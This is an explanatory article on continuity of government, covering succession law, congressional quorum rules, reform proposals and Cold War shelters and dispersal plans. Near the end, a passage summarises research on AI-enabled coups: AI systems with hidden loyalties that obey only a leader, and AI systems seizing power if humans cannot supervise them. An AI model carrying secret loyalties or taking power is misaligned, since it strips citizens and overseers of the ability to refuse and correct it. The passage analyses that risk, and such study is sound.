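# Continuity of government and human command during a technological attack

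## What has to survive for a government to stay in command?

Continuity of government is the set of arrangements that keep lawful leadership and the basic functions of government working through a catastrophe. A state typically names in advance who replaces a dead or missing leader, prepares an alternative workplace for officials, and keeps backup communications. Some of these arrangements are as old as written constitutions, and the rest came with bombers and missiles. *Continuity of Government* (Relyea, 2003), a short history for the United States Congress, describes assassins, spies and saboteurs as the main worries of American officials before the Second World War. Elaborate planning began only after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and both countries acquired aircraft and missiles that could reach the other's capital.

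Many of today's plans are based on ones from that period, but they now face a wider range of threats. A technological attack works largely through computers, networks, surveillance, electronic warfare, forged media or precision weapons. It may also be a decapitation attack, meant to disable a state by killing its leaders or cutting them off. The attacker could be another state or an AI system outside human control, which is a newer concern. Whether the old plans would still work depends first on what they have to preserve.

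### Leaders, ministries and command

Continuity of operations is narrower than continuity of government. It means keeping an agency's staff, sites, records and systems able to do its essential work. Petersen (2005), in *Executive Branch Continuity of Operations (COOP)*, separates the two by what they protect. Continuity of government covers leaders and officials, while continuity of operations covers staff, buildings, technology and data.

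A government's leaders and the systems they work through can each fail without the other. Cunningham (2013), in *The Need for a Canadian Continuity of Government Policy*, describes invented disasters in Ottawa. In one, a new member of parliament plugs an infected memory stick into a government computer, and two hours later the whole parliamentary network is down. Nobody is hurt and every leader is still lawfully in office, but mail, schedules and documents are out of reach for weeks and government work slows drastically. Washington had a mild version of this on 11 September 2001, when federal offices evacuated. They reopened the next day, but Petersen reports that some agency heads realised their plans would not have coped with a longer absence.

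In another of Cunningham's scenarios, a pilot flies an airliner into Parliament during the Speech from the Throne, killing the prime minister, the governor general and most legislators. The departments still have their clerks and files, and could presumably go on paying pensions. The chief justice steps in for the governor general at once, but nobody can quickly reassemble a cabinet or a parliament, so almost no one is entitled to direct the departments.

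Official usage varies more than these cases suggest. The *Federal Continuity Directive* (2023), from the American disaster agency FEMA, applies "continuity of government" to each branch of government separately and uses another term for all three together. Cunningham found that New Zealand's cabinet manual used the phrase to mean a smooth handover between administrations. Canadian law required a minister to arrange the continuity of "constitutional government" but never defined it. The definition affects how large a relocation site must be. A legal study that Canada's emergency planners commissioned in 1990 estimated that a site would need room for 54 to 100 people for the executive alone, and for 320 to 350 if it also housed the bare minimum of legislators and judges.

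Command capacity is the ability of lawful decision-makers to learn what is happening, decide, reach those who must act, be believed and be obeyed. A government can lack it even when its leaders are alive and its ministries are working. NATO comes close to this idea in its requirement for assured continuity of government, which *Resilience, civil preparedness and Article 3* (2024) puts first among seven requirements against which member states measure their preparedness. CIMIC-COE's *Seven baseline requirements*, a handbook chapter on civil-military cooperation, describes the purpose of that requirement as the ability to "make decisions, communicate them, and enforce them in a crisis".

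### A chain of five conditions

Taken apart a little further, command needs five things to be true at once:

1. A lawful decision-maker is alive and able to act.
2. That person knows what is happening.
3. That person can reach those who must act.
4. Those people believe that the order is genuine.
5. They obey it, and have the means to carry it out.

The longer list makes it easier to see failures that can be missed when using only NATO's three verbs. For example, a minister may decide promptly but on false information, or an order may arrive intact at a barracks where nobody believes it.

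Suppose that each of the five conditions has a 95% chance of holding in a given crisis, and that they are independent. The chance that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so a government whose every part looks sound would still lose command in nearly one in four such crises. To raise the chance that all five hold to 95%, each condition would need about a 99% chance of holding.

The 95% is only an illustration, but multiplying the probabilities is standard for what engineers call a series system, one that works only if every component works. *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems* (Hausken, 2007) uses the same rule and also assumes independence. Real links are not independent, since a single network break-in might stop a leader from both receiving information and sending orders. This matters less for the chain as a whole than one might expect. The chain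 would hold 95% of the time if all the failures came from one shared cause, and 75% of the time if no two failures ever coincided.

It is much less safe to assume that each link's 95% reliability is fixed, because an attacker can choose which links to hit, unlike a storm or ordinary wear. Hausken therefore treats the reliability of each component as the outcome of a contest. In a simple version of his formula, reliability equals t / (t + T), where t is the defender's effort on that component and T is the attacker's. A component is then 95% reliable when the defender puts in 19 times as much effort as the attacker.

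Suppose a government puts 19 units into each of four links and only 5 into the last, perhaps because it saw checking that orders are genuine as a clerical matter. An attacker with 5 units could put one on each link, which would leave the chain at 68%. Putting all 5 on the last link would leave the chain at 50%. The government has used 81 units in total, but adding more to the other four links achieves nothing as long as the attacker stays on the last one.

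*Optimal Resource Allocation for Security in Reliability Systems* (Azaiez and Bier, 2004) works out how to defend a system against an attacker who can see the defences and wants the cheapest way to disable it. In a series system, the attacker starts with the component that offers the best chance of success for its cost, or the most fragile one if costs are equal. The best defence strengthens that component until it is no more attractive than the next, then strengthens the two together, and so on. This result holds only if a unit of defence provides the same protection everywhere. It also relies on making attacks expensive, and Azaiez and Bier concede that some attacks, including computer attacks, may cost the attacker almost nothing. A government cannot count on making such attacks more expensive, so it has to lower their chance of success or limit what the attacker gains from succeeding.

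New York's emergency operations centre was unevenly protected. The city built it in 1998 with costly ventilation to keep out biological weapons, but put it on the 23rd floor of 7 World Trade Center. eWeek's *Not Just Dumb Bugs Anymore* recounts that some experts questioned the choice at the time, because destroying the building would be much easier than defeating the ventilation. The attackers on 11 September 2001 did not target the building, but it collapsed that day from damage caused by the fall of the two main towers.

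The essay *weakest link fallacy*, however, argues that a properly designed system survives the failure of its weakest part. In its example, a criminal may abuse an electronic card, but the card readers regularly receive an updated list of invalid numbers, so the abuse soon stops. Command has some of this resilience too. The 77% applies to a single attempt, and an order that fails to arrive can be resent by another route if there is time and somebody notices the failure.

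### Ways of protecting the chain

Continuity planners use a fairly small set of methods. Hardening makes a person, site or system more difficult to break, with anything from thick walls to encryption. Dispersal, which FEMA calls distribution, spreads people, equipment and data across several places so that they are not all lost in one attack. Relocation moves chosen staff to a prepared site when they lose their usual one. Redundancy means having a spare, such as a fallback channel, which is a means of communication kept ready in case the usual one fails.

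The remaining methods concern authority. An order of succession is a list, fixed in advance, of who takes over an office when its holder is dead, missing or unable to act. Devolution transfers an organisation's essential work to other staff at another place when headquarters cannot do it. FEMA's version relies on people who already work far from headquarters, so nobody has to travel. Pre-delegation gives subordinates authority in advance to take specified actions if they cannot reach their superiors. It is the only method here that lets an organisation act when the chain of command is broken, but leaders give up some control over when the action happens.

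Redundancy changes the odds of survival most. If two independent channels each work 95% of the time, both fail at once only 0.25% of the time. Hausken shows that such a parallel system shifts the advantage to the defender, because the attacker has to defeat every component. In Azaiez and Bier's model, when all the backups cost the same to attack, the attacker starts with the sturdiest, because failing there shows early that attacking the rest would be wasted effort.

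This protection depends on the backups being truly separate. A common-cause failure is a single fault or attack that disables several backups at once. If the same two channels are each down 5% of the time, but a shared fault, such as the loss of a common power supply, accounts for three of those five percentage points, both will be down together about 3% of the time. That is about twelve times as often as if they failed independently. Successors can also share a point of failure. A long list of them provides cover if one leader has a heart attack, but if they all work in one building, a single bomb could kill them all.

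Cunningham offers a yardstick for a whole programme. He wrote the study as a student at the Canadian Forces College after finding no general theory of the subject, and derived his model from the experience of the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union, Switzerland, Australia, New Zealand and Canada. In his account a government is vulnerable in its key individuals, its assemblies, its buildings and its information. A complete programme has five elements:

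- **Prevention:** finding and stopping threats beforehand.
- **Protection:** guarding what an attacker might still reach.
- **Succession:** replacing leaders, including those only temporarily unable to act.
- **Relocation:** moving to a site that has the records, communications and living space to govern from.
- **Reconstitution:** restoring full, representative government afterwards.

He adds that a good programme is robust, simple, clear, quick to start, constitutional and reversible.

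Most of the methods above fit this scheme. Hardening and dispersal count as protection, and devolution falls between succession and relocation. Pre-delegation has no obvious place, because the model is about keeping or rebuilding a lawful centre, not about acting without one. A larger gap is the lack of a separate element for information. Succession addresses the loss of individuals, relocation the loss of buildings, and reconstitution the loss of assemblies, but information, the remaining vulnerability on Cunningham's list, has to be covered under protection or as part of the equipment at the relocation site. Three of the five conditions of command (being informed, reaching people and being believed) depend on it.

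The model is best used as a checklist. Cunningham found almost nothing on Swiss plans and could not establish whether Britain still had a plan. More broadly, he found that the two superpowers tried to cover all five elements but favoured succession, while smaller states covered several without mastering any. That finding rests on whatever information governments had revealed.

### Cutting, listening and forging

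An attacker can cut a channel, listen to it, or send false messages through it. These attacks threaten the availability, confidentiality and integrity of information, respectively, and FEMA's directive has agencies plan for all three in their data.

A cut line is the easiest of these to notice, because it goes dead and people turn to the fallback. An attacker who listens in leaves the channel working and learns what the government intends and perhaps where its leaders are, which can put their lives at risk. A false message may deceive the leader, or it may deceive the forces by giving orders in the leader's name. The damage can continue after the forgery is discovered, since people who have obeyed one forged order have good reason to doubt the next real one. The remedy for forgery is authentication, which proves that a message comes from its stated sender and has not been altered. Authentication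 does not restore a severed cable or, by itself, keep a message secret.

Extra channels protect against cutting but can make the other two problems worse. Suppose a government sends the same traffic over three independent channels, and an attacker has a 5% chance of cutting each. The chance of losing all three is one in 8,000. If the attacker instead has a 5% chance of intercepting each channel, the chance of intercepting at least one, and so getting all the traffic, is about 14%. Encryption can reduce that risk, but only while the attacker stays out of the devices at either end, where the messages are unencrypted.

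Plans for nuclear war dealt mainly with physical destruction, which made sense at the time. A nuclear weapon destroys antennas, telephone exchanges and the people who operate them, and planners expected the worst damage to come quickly. Under NATO's strategic concept of 1957, which Cunningham quotes, the first phase would last no more than thirty days, with the heaviest nuclear exchange in the first few, followed by a period of indefinite length for reorganising, resupplying and ending the war. Governments had to survive the opening days first, and those days left an enemy little time to benefit from eavesdropping or forged messages. Canada's planners in 1958 accordingly set a minimum of dispersed, secure headquarters outside the capitals, communications to link them, and an emergency national broadcast, all of which guarded against physical loss. Armed forces did use codes to protect secrets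 and check launch orders, but the civil plans that Cunningham describes include few such precautions.

Those plans also assumed that governments would have warning of an attack. Canadian evacuation planning in the mid-1950s assumed three hours, and Petersen found that the American plans still in force in 2001 also expected a warning period. An intruder who is quietly reading a government's mail gives no warning. Governments also don't own all the communications systems they now depend on. According to NATO, commercial companies provide over 70% of the satellite communications used for defence, and about 95% of transatlantic internet traffic, including military messages, runs through undersea cables that are mostly privately owned.

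## Who takes over when leaders are killed or cut off?

Command requires a lawful decision-maker who is alive and able to act, so every state needs a way to replace one quickly. The United States has unusually extensive written rules for this. They usually produce a successor within minutes of a president's death, but they work poorly when a president is alive and out of contact.

### The American line of succession

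When a president dies or resigns, the vice president becomes president. The Twenty-fifth Amendment to the Constitution, in force since 1967, confirms this and sets out how to fill a vacant vice presidency, with the president nominating someone and both houses of Congress voting on the nominee. Congress first used this procedure in 1973, after Spiro Agnew resigned as vice president. The Senate approved Gerald Ford on 27 November and the House a week later, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, the 25th Amendment gets its first test*. The vice presidency had been empty for about eight weeks, and in that time the next in line to Richard Nixon, a Republican, was a Democratic Speaker of the House.

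The Speaker held that place under the Presidential Succession Act of 1947, which applies when neither a president nor a vice president can serve. *Vacancy in offices of both President and Vice President* (2024), the law's text in the U.S. Code, lists the Speaker first, then the president pro tempore of the Senate (by custom the majority party's longest-serving senator), then fifteen cabinet secretaries, from State down to Homeland Security. Each would only act as president, and would have to give up their old post. Secretaries qualify only if they meet the constitutional requirements for a president, took office with the Senate's consent before the emergency, and are not under impeachment.

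Between 1886 and 1947, the cabinet came directly after the vice president in the line of succession. Relyea recounts that Harry Truman asked Congress to change this because he thought it undemocratic for presidents to choose their own successors by choosing a cabinet. Ornstein (2026), in *25 Year Later, We Still Haven't Dealt with the Continuity Gaps*, sets out the case against Truman's solution. The Constitution lets Congress name an "officer" as successor, which may mean only an executive official. Under the Act, the presidency can also pass to the party that lost the election, so an attacker who wanted a change of party might need to kill only two people.

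Everyone in the presidential line of succession works in Washington, and nearly all of them sit in one room during a State of the Union address. By custom, one eligible cabinet member stays away at a guarded place. This designated survivor has no special rank and takes over only if everyone higher in the line is dead or unable to act.

Departments have their own orders of succession. Relyea lists several that President George W. Bush signed from December 2001 onward to settle who runs a department after an attack kills or disables its secretary. These orders keep a department working, but lawyers dispute whether an acting secretary could become president if the Senate had confirmed them only for a lower post.

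### If an attack kills most of the line

Suppose a bomb destroys the Capitol during the State of the Union. The president, vice president and Speaker are dead, and rescuers cannot find the president pro tempore or any of the cabinet members who attended. The agriculture secretary, who is the designated survivor, takes the oath, which ends her cabinet job, and becomes acting president. On paper she could serve for the rest of the term.

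Two days later, rescuers dig out the treasury secretary alive. He ranks above her, but she remains acting president because the Act doesn't let a more senior cabinet member displace one who is already acting as president. If the rescuers find the president pro tempore instead, he can take over by resigning from the Senate, which would leave her with no office. She would also have to give way if the president or vice president were found alive and fit.

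The surviving members of the House could elect another rival, a new Speaker, who would also outrank her. The Continuity of Government Commission's *Preserving Our Institutions* (2003) describes a House reduced to five members, three of whom could pick a Speaker who would then become president. Two Washington think tanks, the American Enterprise Institute and Brookings, founded this private commission after the attacks of 2001. Ornstein, who helped to create it, adds that a Speaker could blackmail an acting president by threatening to take the job. The Speaker would have to give up the speakership and a seat in the House to carry out the threat, but an acting president could hardly ignore it.

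### If the leader is alive but silent

If the president is healthy, in a shelter or on an aircraft, but every communications link has failed, power does not pass to anyone automatically. A president who expects to be out of action can hand over power by letter, as some have before an anaesthetic, but a president who is cut off has no way to send one.

The Twenty-fifth Amendment also allows the vice president and a majority of the heads of the executive departments (eight of fifteen) to declare in writing that the president is "unable to discharge the powers and duties of his office". The vice president then takes over immediately. The amendment does not define inability, and the phrase is broad enough to cover a president whom nobody can reach. But at least nine people have to reach one another, agree, and get a letter to the Speaker and the president pro tempore, perhaps over the same networks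 that have just failed. If the vice president and the fifteen department heads each had an even chance of being in contact, independently of the others, the chance of assembling the vice president and at least eight department heads would be one in four.

The vice president and the secretaries would also have to judge how long the president must be out of contact before they declare the president unable to serve. An hour of silence might only mean a broken antenna. While they wait, nobody can make the decisions reserved for the president. But if they act too early, the president may still be giving orders to whoever can hear them, and two people would each believe they are in command. A president who regains contact can reclaim power by letter, which somebody would have to authenticate. The vice president and the secretaries then have four days to object, and if they do, Congress has about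 three weeks to settle the matter. This timetable is better suited to a medical emergency such as a stroke than to an attack that unfolds in hours.

If the vice president is silent too, this route cannot be used because it requires the vice president's signature. The 1947 Act covers the "inability" of both, but it does not assign anyone to determine it. A Speaker could only announce that the condition had been met and hope that others agreed.

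If succession reaches the cabinet, the acting president is the highest-ranking member "not under disability". A secretary of state who is well but has no working phone is not obviously disabled. Read literally, the Act might already have made her acting president without her knowing it, while the treasury secretary gave orders with no right to do so. Pre-delegated authority can let the armed forces take particular military actions in the meantime, but it does not settle who is acting president.

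The United Kingdom has no line of succession for its prime minister. The monarch appoints whoever is most likely to command the confidence of the House of Commons, and a deputy prime minister has no automatic claim to the job. When Boris Johnson went into intensive care with Covid-19 in April 2020, he had already asked Dominic Raab, the foreign secretary, to deputise for him, and the cabinet went on deciding collectively. This arrangement works fairly well when only one person cannot act, because ministers hold most legal powers in their own right and any secretary of state can generally use the powers of another. It would work badly if an attack killed most of the cabinet, since no survivor would have an obvious claim to lead and the governing party might be unable to meet and choose a leader.

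British law does, however, provide for an absent monarch. Under the Regency Act 1937, any three of five named people (the monarch's spouse and four senior office-holders) can declare that the monarch is "for some definite cause not available". This covers a captured king without requiring anyone to declare him ill. If each person again has an even chance of being available, the chance of assembling three of the five is one in two, compared with one in four for a vice president and eight secretaries. An unexplained silence might still not qualify, because the declaration requires evidence of a definite cause.

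### A Congress too small to act

A president who takes over after a disaster needs Congress to provide money, pass laws and confirm a new vice president. Most states let their governor fill an empty Senate seat temporarily, but only voters can fill a House seat. In *Continuity of Congress*, Petersen (2024) counted 113 House vacancies since September 2002 and found that seats stayed empty for an average of 136 days before a special election.

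Congress tried to shorten House vacancies in 2005. If the Speaker announces more than 100 vacancies, states must generally hold special elections within 49 days. Only four of the 109 special elections in Petersen's count met that deadline, and in at least two of those four the departing member had given months of notice. *Elections* (2024), a survey by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that 19 of the 33 state election officials who replied had never heard of the law. Several thought they could comply, but others doubted they could fit in a primary to choose the candidates. The 49 days also don't begin until the Speaker announces the vacancies, so the House would first need a living Speaker and a reasonably good count of the dead.

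Until the elections, the House can do business only if a quorum is present. By long practice, a quorum is a majority of the members who are elected, sworn and living. Members who die no longer count toward that total, but members in a coma still do. The first two rows below are examples from Rogers (2022), a former lawyer for the House Rules Committee, in which members are too ill to vote. The other rows apply the same practice to deaths.

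| What happens to the 435 members | Quorum | Able to vote | Can the House act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 are incapacitated | 218 | 260 | Yes |
| 300 are incapacitated | 218 | 135 | No |
| 300 die | 68 | 135 | Yes |
| 430 die | 3 | 5 | Yes |

Like the presidency, the House has clearer rules for death than for incapacity or disappearance. A 2005 rule tries to close this gap by letting members exclude the missing and incapacitated, as well as the dead, from the quorum count after two long roll calls and a report from the House's sergeant at arms. Its defenders wanted to settle the matter before anyone knew which party would gain. Its critics think the Constitution requires a majority of all seats, so opponents could later challenge any law passed by the reduced House.

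Congress has little experience with missing members. A plane carrying Representatives Hale Boggs and Nick Begich vanished over Alaska in October 1972, and searchers never found the bodies. Juries declared both men presumed dead, and their successors took their seats 155 and 141 days after the crash. An incapacitated member can be absent for longer. Senator Karl Mundt had a stroke in 1969 and kept his seat for another 1,137 days without returning to the Senate. According to Petersen, expulsion appears to be the only way to remove such a member before the next general election.

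### Proposals for reform

The Continuity of Government Commission's first report, in 2003, called for a constitutional amendment allowing temporary replacements for dead members of the House and incapacitated members of both chambers. Its second, *The Continuity of the Presidency* (2009), proposed removing congressional leaders from the presidential line of succession. The vice president and the four most senior cabinet secretaries would come first, followed by four or five new officers living outside Washington. If the presidency and vice presidency both fell vacant in the first half of a term, voters would choose a new president within five months. This partly answers Truman's complaint, because an appointed successor would not hold power for long.

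A reconvened commission returned to Congress in 2022. Its co-chair, Shalala (2022), said in *Ensuring the Continuity of Congress* that it now wanted a temporary replacement for every House member who died, even if only a few had. A threshold would require a reliable count, which might be impossible after an attack, and replacing every member would also discourage an enemy from killing a few to change the majority. Each member would list possible replacements in advance. If more than half of a chamber's members were dead or incapacitated, the incapacitated would also get temporary replacements, and could return by declaring themselves fit. The commission also wanted to repeal the 2005 quorum rule.

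The new commission's core recommendation for the presidential line of succession was to include only cabinet members, according to the key points on the Election Law Blog. This would remove the Speaker's power over an acting president. But cabinet members all work in the same city, and this change alone would not solve that problem, which the 2009 plan had addressed directly.

Rogers objects to appointed House members on principle. Every House member in history has been elected, and he warns that after a disaster an appointed president, Senate and House could be running the country together. His view has had plenty of support in the House, which rejected an amendment for temporary appointments by 353 votes to 63 in 2004. But without appointments, the country would spend the first weeks after a massacre with either no House or one that represents only the districts whose members survived.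 A stand-in from a dead member's own list seems closer to what the voters chose than either of these.

Little has changed since. The latest proposed amendment, introduced on 2 July 2026, follows the 2022 model: members would list at least five designees, and the state's governor would pick one within ten days of a death. PolicySoup's *H.J. Res. 199 (119th)* (2026) shows it still with the House Judiciary Committee. A bill from April 2026, reproduced in The Lobby News' *SET Act* (2026), would make states fill any House vacancy within 180 days. It is also in committee. Both will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it acts first. The proposed amendment covers only deaths, so even if the states ratified it, the seats of members who were missing or in a coma still could not be filled.

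Brian Baird, the former congressman who proposed the 2004 amendment, said in Roll Call's *What happens if we do die?* (2026) that members were failing to meet an obligation. Others quoted there suggest that Congress has delayed because many members assume the parties would pull together in an emergency, as they did in 2001.

### Secrecy and the seizure of power

Arrangements that let a few people govern after a catastrophe could also help a few people seize power when no catastrophe has happened. The danger grows when outsiders cannot see the arrangements. Relyea notes that much of American continuity planning is secret, including the full text of the directive that governed it from 1998. Since the 1950s, officials have also kept draft orders, known as presidential emergency action documents, ready for a president to sign in an emergency. The government has never published a current one.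 Declassified records show that some early versions provided for censorship and for the detention of people the authorities considered dangerous.

In 2007 President Bush issued a new continuity directive with classified annexes. Peter DeFazio, a member of the House Homeland Security Committee, asked to read the annexes in the secure room where members see secret material, and the White House refused. The government has good reason to hide the location of a shelter or the route a successor would take. It has much less reason to hide the legal powers a president would claim, and hardly any to hide them from a committee meeting behind closed doors. Secrecy can also weaken the plan, since officials are more likely to doubt an unfamiliar successor who cites a document they have never seen.

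So far, anyone who abused such powers has needed many other people to cooperate. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers moved slowly or avoided using force, and legislators climbed fences to get in. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 of the 300 members voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn.

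Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this check. Even dictators need soldiers and civil servants, any of whom may refuse an order. If AI systems did that work and obeyed only the person at the top, nobody would be left to refuse. The systems might also have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or a small group might keep the most powerful systems to itself. Davidson and colleagues think heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies are the most likely to attempt such a coup, and that it could happen even in an established democracy.

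Obedience is also one of the five things that command depends on, so continuity planners have a legitimate reason to want systems that carry out orders without fail. They would want such systems even more in a crisis that had killed or scattered staff. However, the argument assumes that AI surpasses the best human experts at things like weapons development, strategy and cyberattack, and that institutions have handed it much of their work. A government that kept people in the key posts would be harder to capture but probably slower to act. The person seizing power would also run a risk. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* at the online forum LessWrong points out that if leaders cannot rely on humans to supervise their AI systems, those systems could easily take power themselves.

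One safeguard is a time limit, which works best if the person holding the power cannot extend it. Under the American National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the same emergency every year since 1979. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is stricter, because emergency regulations expire after 30 days at most, and within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both houses approve them. But legislative review works only if the legislature can meet. South Korea's had to assemble at least 151 members in the middle of the night, and a US House with 300 members in hospital could not have assembled a majority. Reforms that keep Congress able to vote therefore also protect against abuse.

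Dual control is a further safeguard, requiring two people from separate institutions to approve an order before it takes effect. It is less reliable than depending on one person, because if each is available 95% of the time, independently, both are available only about 90% of the time. If any two of three people can approve an order, enough of them are available about 99% of the time, and still nobody can act alone. The gain in reliability over one person disappears if each has less than an even chance of being reachable, or if all three depend on the same building or messaging system. If AI systems carry out the orders, the rule would also have to cover changes to the systems' instructions, because anyone who could rewrite those alone could remove the need for a second approval.

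## How did Cold War governments plan to survive a strike on their leaders?

An order of succession works only if an attack leaves someone on the list alive and able to command. Cold War governments first tried to ensure this with deep shelters. As missiles became able to destroy almost any shelter whose location the enemy knew, American planners turned to aircraft, vehicles and scattered teams of successors. Declassified records show that many of the planners doubted these measures would be enough.

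### Shelters underground

In the 1950s the United States built two shelters inside mountains near Washington, Mount Weather for civilian officials and Raven Rock for the armed forces. The rock would absorb blast, filters would keep out fallout, and stored food and fuel would let people work until they could safely leave. According to Time's *The Doomsday Blueprints*, Mount Weather had a crematorium and could hold two or three times as many people as it had bunks. Leo Bourassa, who once ran the site, said he would have told guards to shoot anyone not on the roster who tried to enter, including officials' relatives. Excluding relatives made officials less likely to come. Chief Justice Earl Warren reportedly handed back his evacuation pass when he learned there was none for his wife.

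Congress had its own bunker under the Greenbrier, a luxury hotel in West Virginia about 250 miles from Washington, so that no single weapon could kill both the legislature and the executive once they had relocated. Builders finished it in 1962, using a new hotel wing as cover. It had chambers for both houses and beds for about 1,100 people, roughly two per member. A small government crew maintained it while posing as the hotel's television repairmen. The bunker could keep out fallout but not withstand a direct hit, so it depended on the Soviet Union not knowing about it. It also depended on warning, because members would have needed hours to get there. The government gave it up after the Washington Post revealed it in 1992.

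Britain prepared a single headquarters for its central government in a former stone quarry in Wiltshire, with room for about 4,000 people. Putting everyone together made governing easier, but one successful strike could have killed them all. By the late 1960s officials no longer trusted that the site was secret, so they replaced it with a plan called Python. Small groups of ministers and officials would scatter, and each group could take over if the others died. Denmark split its government between two bunkers, one about 60 metres below a forest in Jutland and the other on Zealand, so that part of the government would survive if either bunker was lost.

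The Soviet Union built deeper shelters for its leaders. In 1988, the Pentagon's booklet *Soviet Military Power* described shelters hundreds of metres below Moscow, with secret underground railway lines that let leaders leave without appearing above ground. American planners had already made these leaders and their shelters priority targets. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* shows this from the declassified outline of a briefing Reagan received in 1982.

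### Why a known shelter stopped being safe

The usual measure of a missile's accuracy is the radius, C, within which half of the warheads aimed at a point will land. If a shelter fails whenever a warhead lands within a distance R, the chance that one working warhead destroys it is roughly 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²). When R and C are equal, that is 50%. Halving C raises it to 94%, and halving C again raises it above 99.99%. Bigger warheads help much less, because R grows only with the cube root of the explosive yield. An attacker would need eight times the yield to match the effect of halving C.

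*Strategic Command, Control, and Communications* (Hamre, Davison and Tarpgaard, 1981), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, concluded that Soviet missiles had become accurate enough to leave almost any fixed site with little chance of surviving a direct nuclear attack. The Office of the Historian's *Paper Prepared in the National Security Council*, a partly declassified study from June 1980, noted that the locations of the main federal relocation sites were public and assumed that the Soviet Union would use as many warheads as it needed to destroy them. Secrecy had also failed in Britain, where a group calling itself Spies for Peace published the location of a regional government bunker in 1963.

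Missiles also left leaders less time to reach a shelter. Bombers would have taken hours to arrive, but Hamre and colleagues estimate that a land-based Soviet missile would have taken about 30 minutes, and one launched from a submarine off the coast 15 minutes or less. The president would have had less time than that, because officers first had to detect and confirm the launch.

*Declassified Pentagon History Provides Hair-Raising Scenarios of U.S. Vulnerabilities to Nuclear Attack* (Burr, 2012) publishes and summarises a history by the Joint Chiefs of Staff. According to that history, explosions at high altitude could cut warning time to seven minutes, partly through electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that damages electronics and power lines. The history also cites a 1978 finding by the Defense Science Board, a panel of Pentagon advisers, that a president who was in Washington when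 an attack began could command the forces until the missiles arrived, or try to escape, "but not both".

Evacuation plans could fail even in a drill. In February 1977 Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, ordered a surprise test of the White House evacuation plan. According to *The Three-Body Problem*, a study by the Washington defence think tank CSBA, the helicopter arrived late and nobody could find most of the officials it was supposed to collect.

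### Aircraft, ships and trucks

An aircraft in flight is very hard to hit with a ballistic missile, because the missile flies to a fixed point chosen before launch. From February 1961 until July 1990, the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, always had a command aircraft in the air with a general on board, under a programme called Looking Glass. If an attack destroyed the command's underground headquarters, the general could take over and carry out the president's orders. A separate aircraft, the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, waited on the ground near Washington for the president. The Navy also ran a floating command post until 1970.

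These aircraft gave the government only a little more time. Hamre and colleagues pointed out that the aircraft still needed long runways and elaborate support equipment, which might no longer exist after a nuclear attack. The presidential aircraft also had to take off with the president aboard. One alternative was a set of command posts in trucks, some of which would always be driving at random and in secret. The trucks would gradually take over as the aircraft landed. The study estimated that a package built around the trucks would cost $1.8 billion more over ten years than maintaining the existing system, at a time when the United States expected to spend over $130 billion on nuclear forces in five years.

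In the 1980 paper released by the Office of the Historian, planners compared places from which a presidential successor could govern. Censors have removed the name of one option that appears to be airborne. The ratings for the others were:

| Where the successor would be | Survival | Endurance | Ability to do the job | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine | High | Good | Poor | High |
| Surface ship | Low to moderate | Good | Poor to moderate | High |
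| Prepared site, staying put | Low to moderate | Good | Good | Moderate to very high |
| Prepared sites, moving between them | Moderate to high | Good | Moderate to good | Low to high |
| Ordinary buildings, staying put | Low | Good | Good | Very low |
| Ordinary buildings, moving between them | High | Moderate to good | Moderate to good | Low to moderate |
| Convoy, fully mobile | High | Poor | Poor | High |

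The best hiding places for a president's successor tended to be harder to govern from. A submarine is safe while it stays silent, but a president has to send many messages, and each transmission could help an enemy find the boat. Getting the president on board in time would also have been extremely difficult. A ship's radio traffic could also reveal its position, and a Soviet submarine might already be following it when the war began.

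The planners tentatively favoured having small teams move at random between ordinary buildings such as motels, schools and armouries, carrying their communications equipment with them. They warned that their analysis was not definitive, but a simple calculation shows the basic logic. Suppose a successor hides at random in one of 650 sites, the largest number of prepared sites the planners considered, and each site takes one warhead to destroy. An attacker who did not know which site to hit would have to destroy 585 of them for a 90% chance of killing that successor. Destroying 585 sites would give a 59% chance of killing all of five successors who had chosen their sites independently, and a 35% chance of killing all of ten. An attacker who could follow the teams, or read a list of where they were going, would need at most ten warheads to kill all ten.

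### Spare presidents under Carter and Reagan

Carter adopted the idea of dispersing successors. According to the Office of the Historian, false alarms of nuclear attack in November 1979 and June 1980 had added to White House worries about command and communications. On 30 June 1980 Carter signed Presidential Directive 58, which is now partly declassified (Office of the Historian, *Presidential Directive/NSC–58*, 1980). It required the presidency to survive repeated nuclear attacks over a long period while remaining able to command the forces, negotiate with allies and enemies, and run the country. The directive called for a system that could support at least five successors by 1984 and at least ten by the late 1980s. It also required FEMA to improve ways of finding, contacting and authenticating scattered successors, so that people could establish who was legally president.

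An interim plan, Operation TREETOP, already existed. Brzezinski (1980), in *Emergency Procedures for Presidential Succession*, told Carter that he could send five potential successors out of Washington with small support teams whenever he thought the situation precarious. The plan had its main test in May 1980, in an exercise called NINE LIVES. As far as FEMA's director knew, this was the first time anyone had exercised the emergency plans for the president and the successors together (FEMA, 1980). The exercise, in which stand-ins played the successors, exposed problems with the helicopters and with communications at the dispersal sites. Participants also lacked a good procedure for deciding whom to send away and when, and the Justice Department had to look into unresolved questions about the law of succession.

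Reagan continued the programme. The White House's *US Civil Defense Policy* (1982) describes continuity of government as part of nuclear deterrence, on the theory that an enemy would gain less from killing a president who could be replaced. In September 1982, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 55, which is still classified. According to the National Security Archive, the directive included the NINE LIVES concept of dispersing and hiding the president's potential successors.

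The journalist James Mann later reported that officials practised with three teams, each of which would leave Washington with a cabinet member ready to act as president and an experienced chief of staff. Dick Cheney, then a congressman, and Donald Rumsfeld, then the head of a drug company, took part. The administration did not ask Congress to write the scheme into law, so a successor who emerged from hiding might have struggled to prove a right to the presidency.

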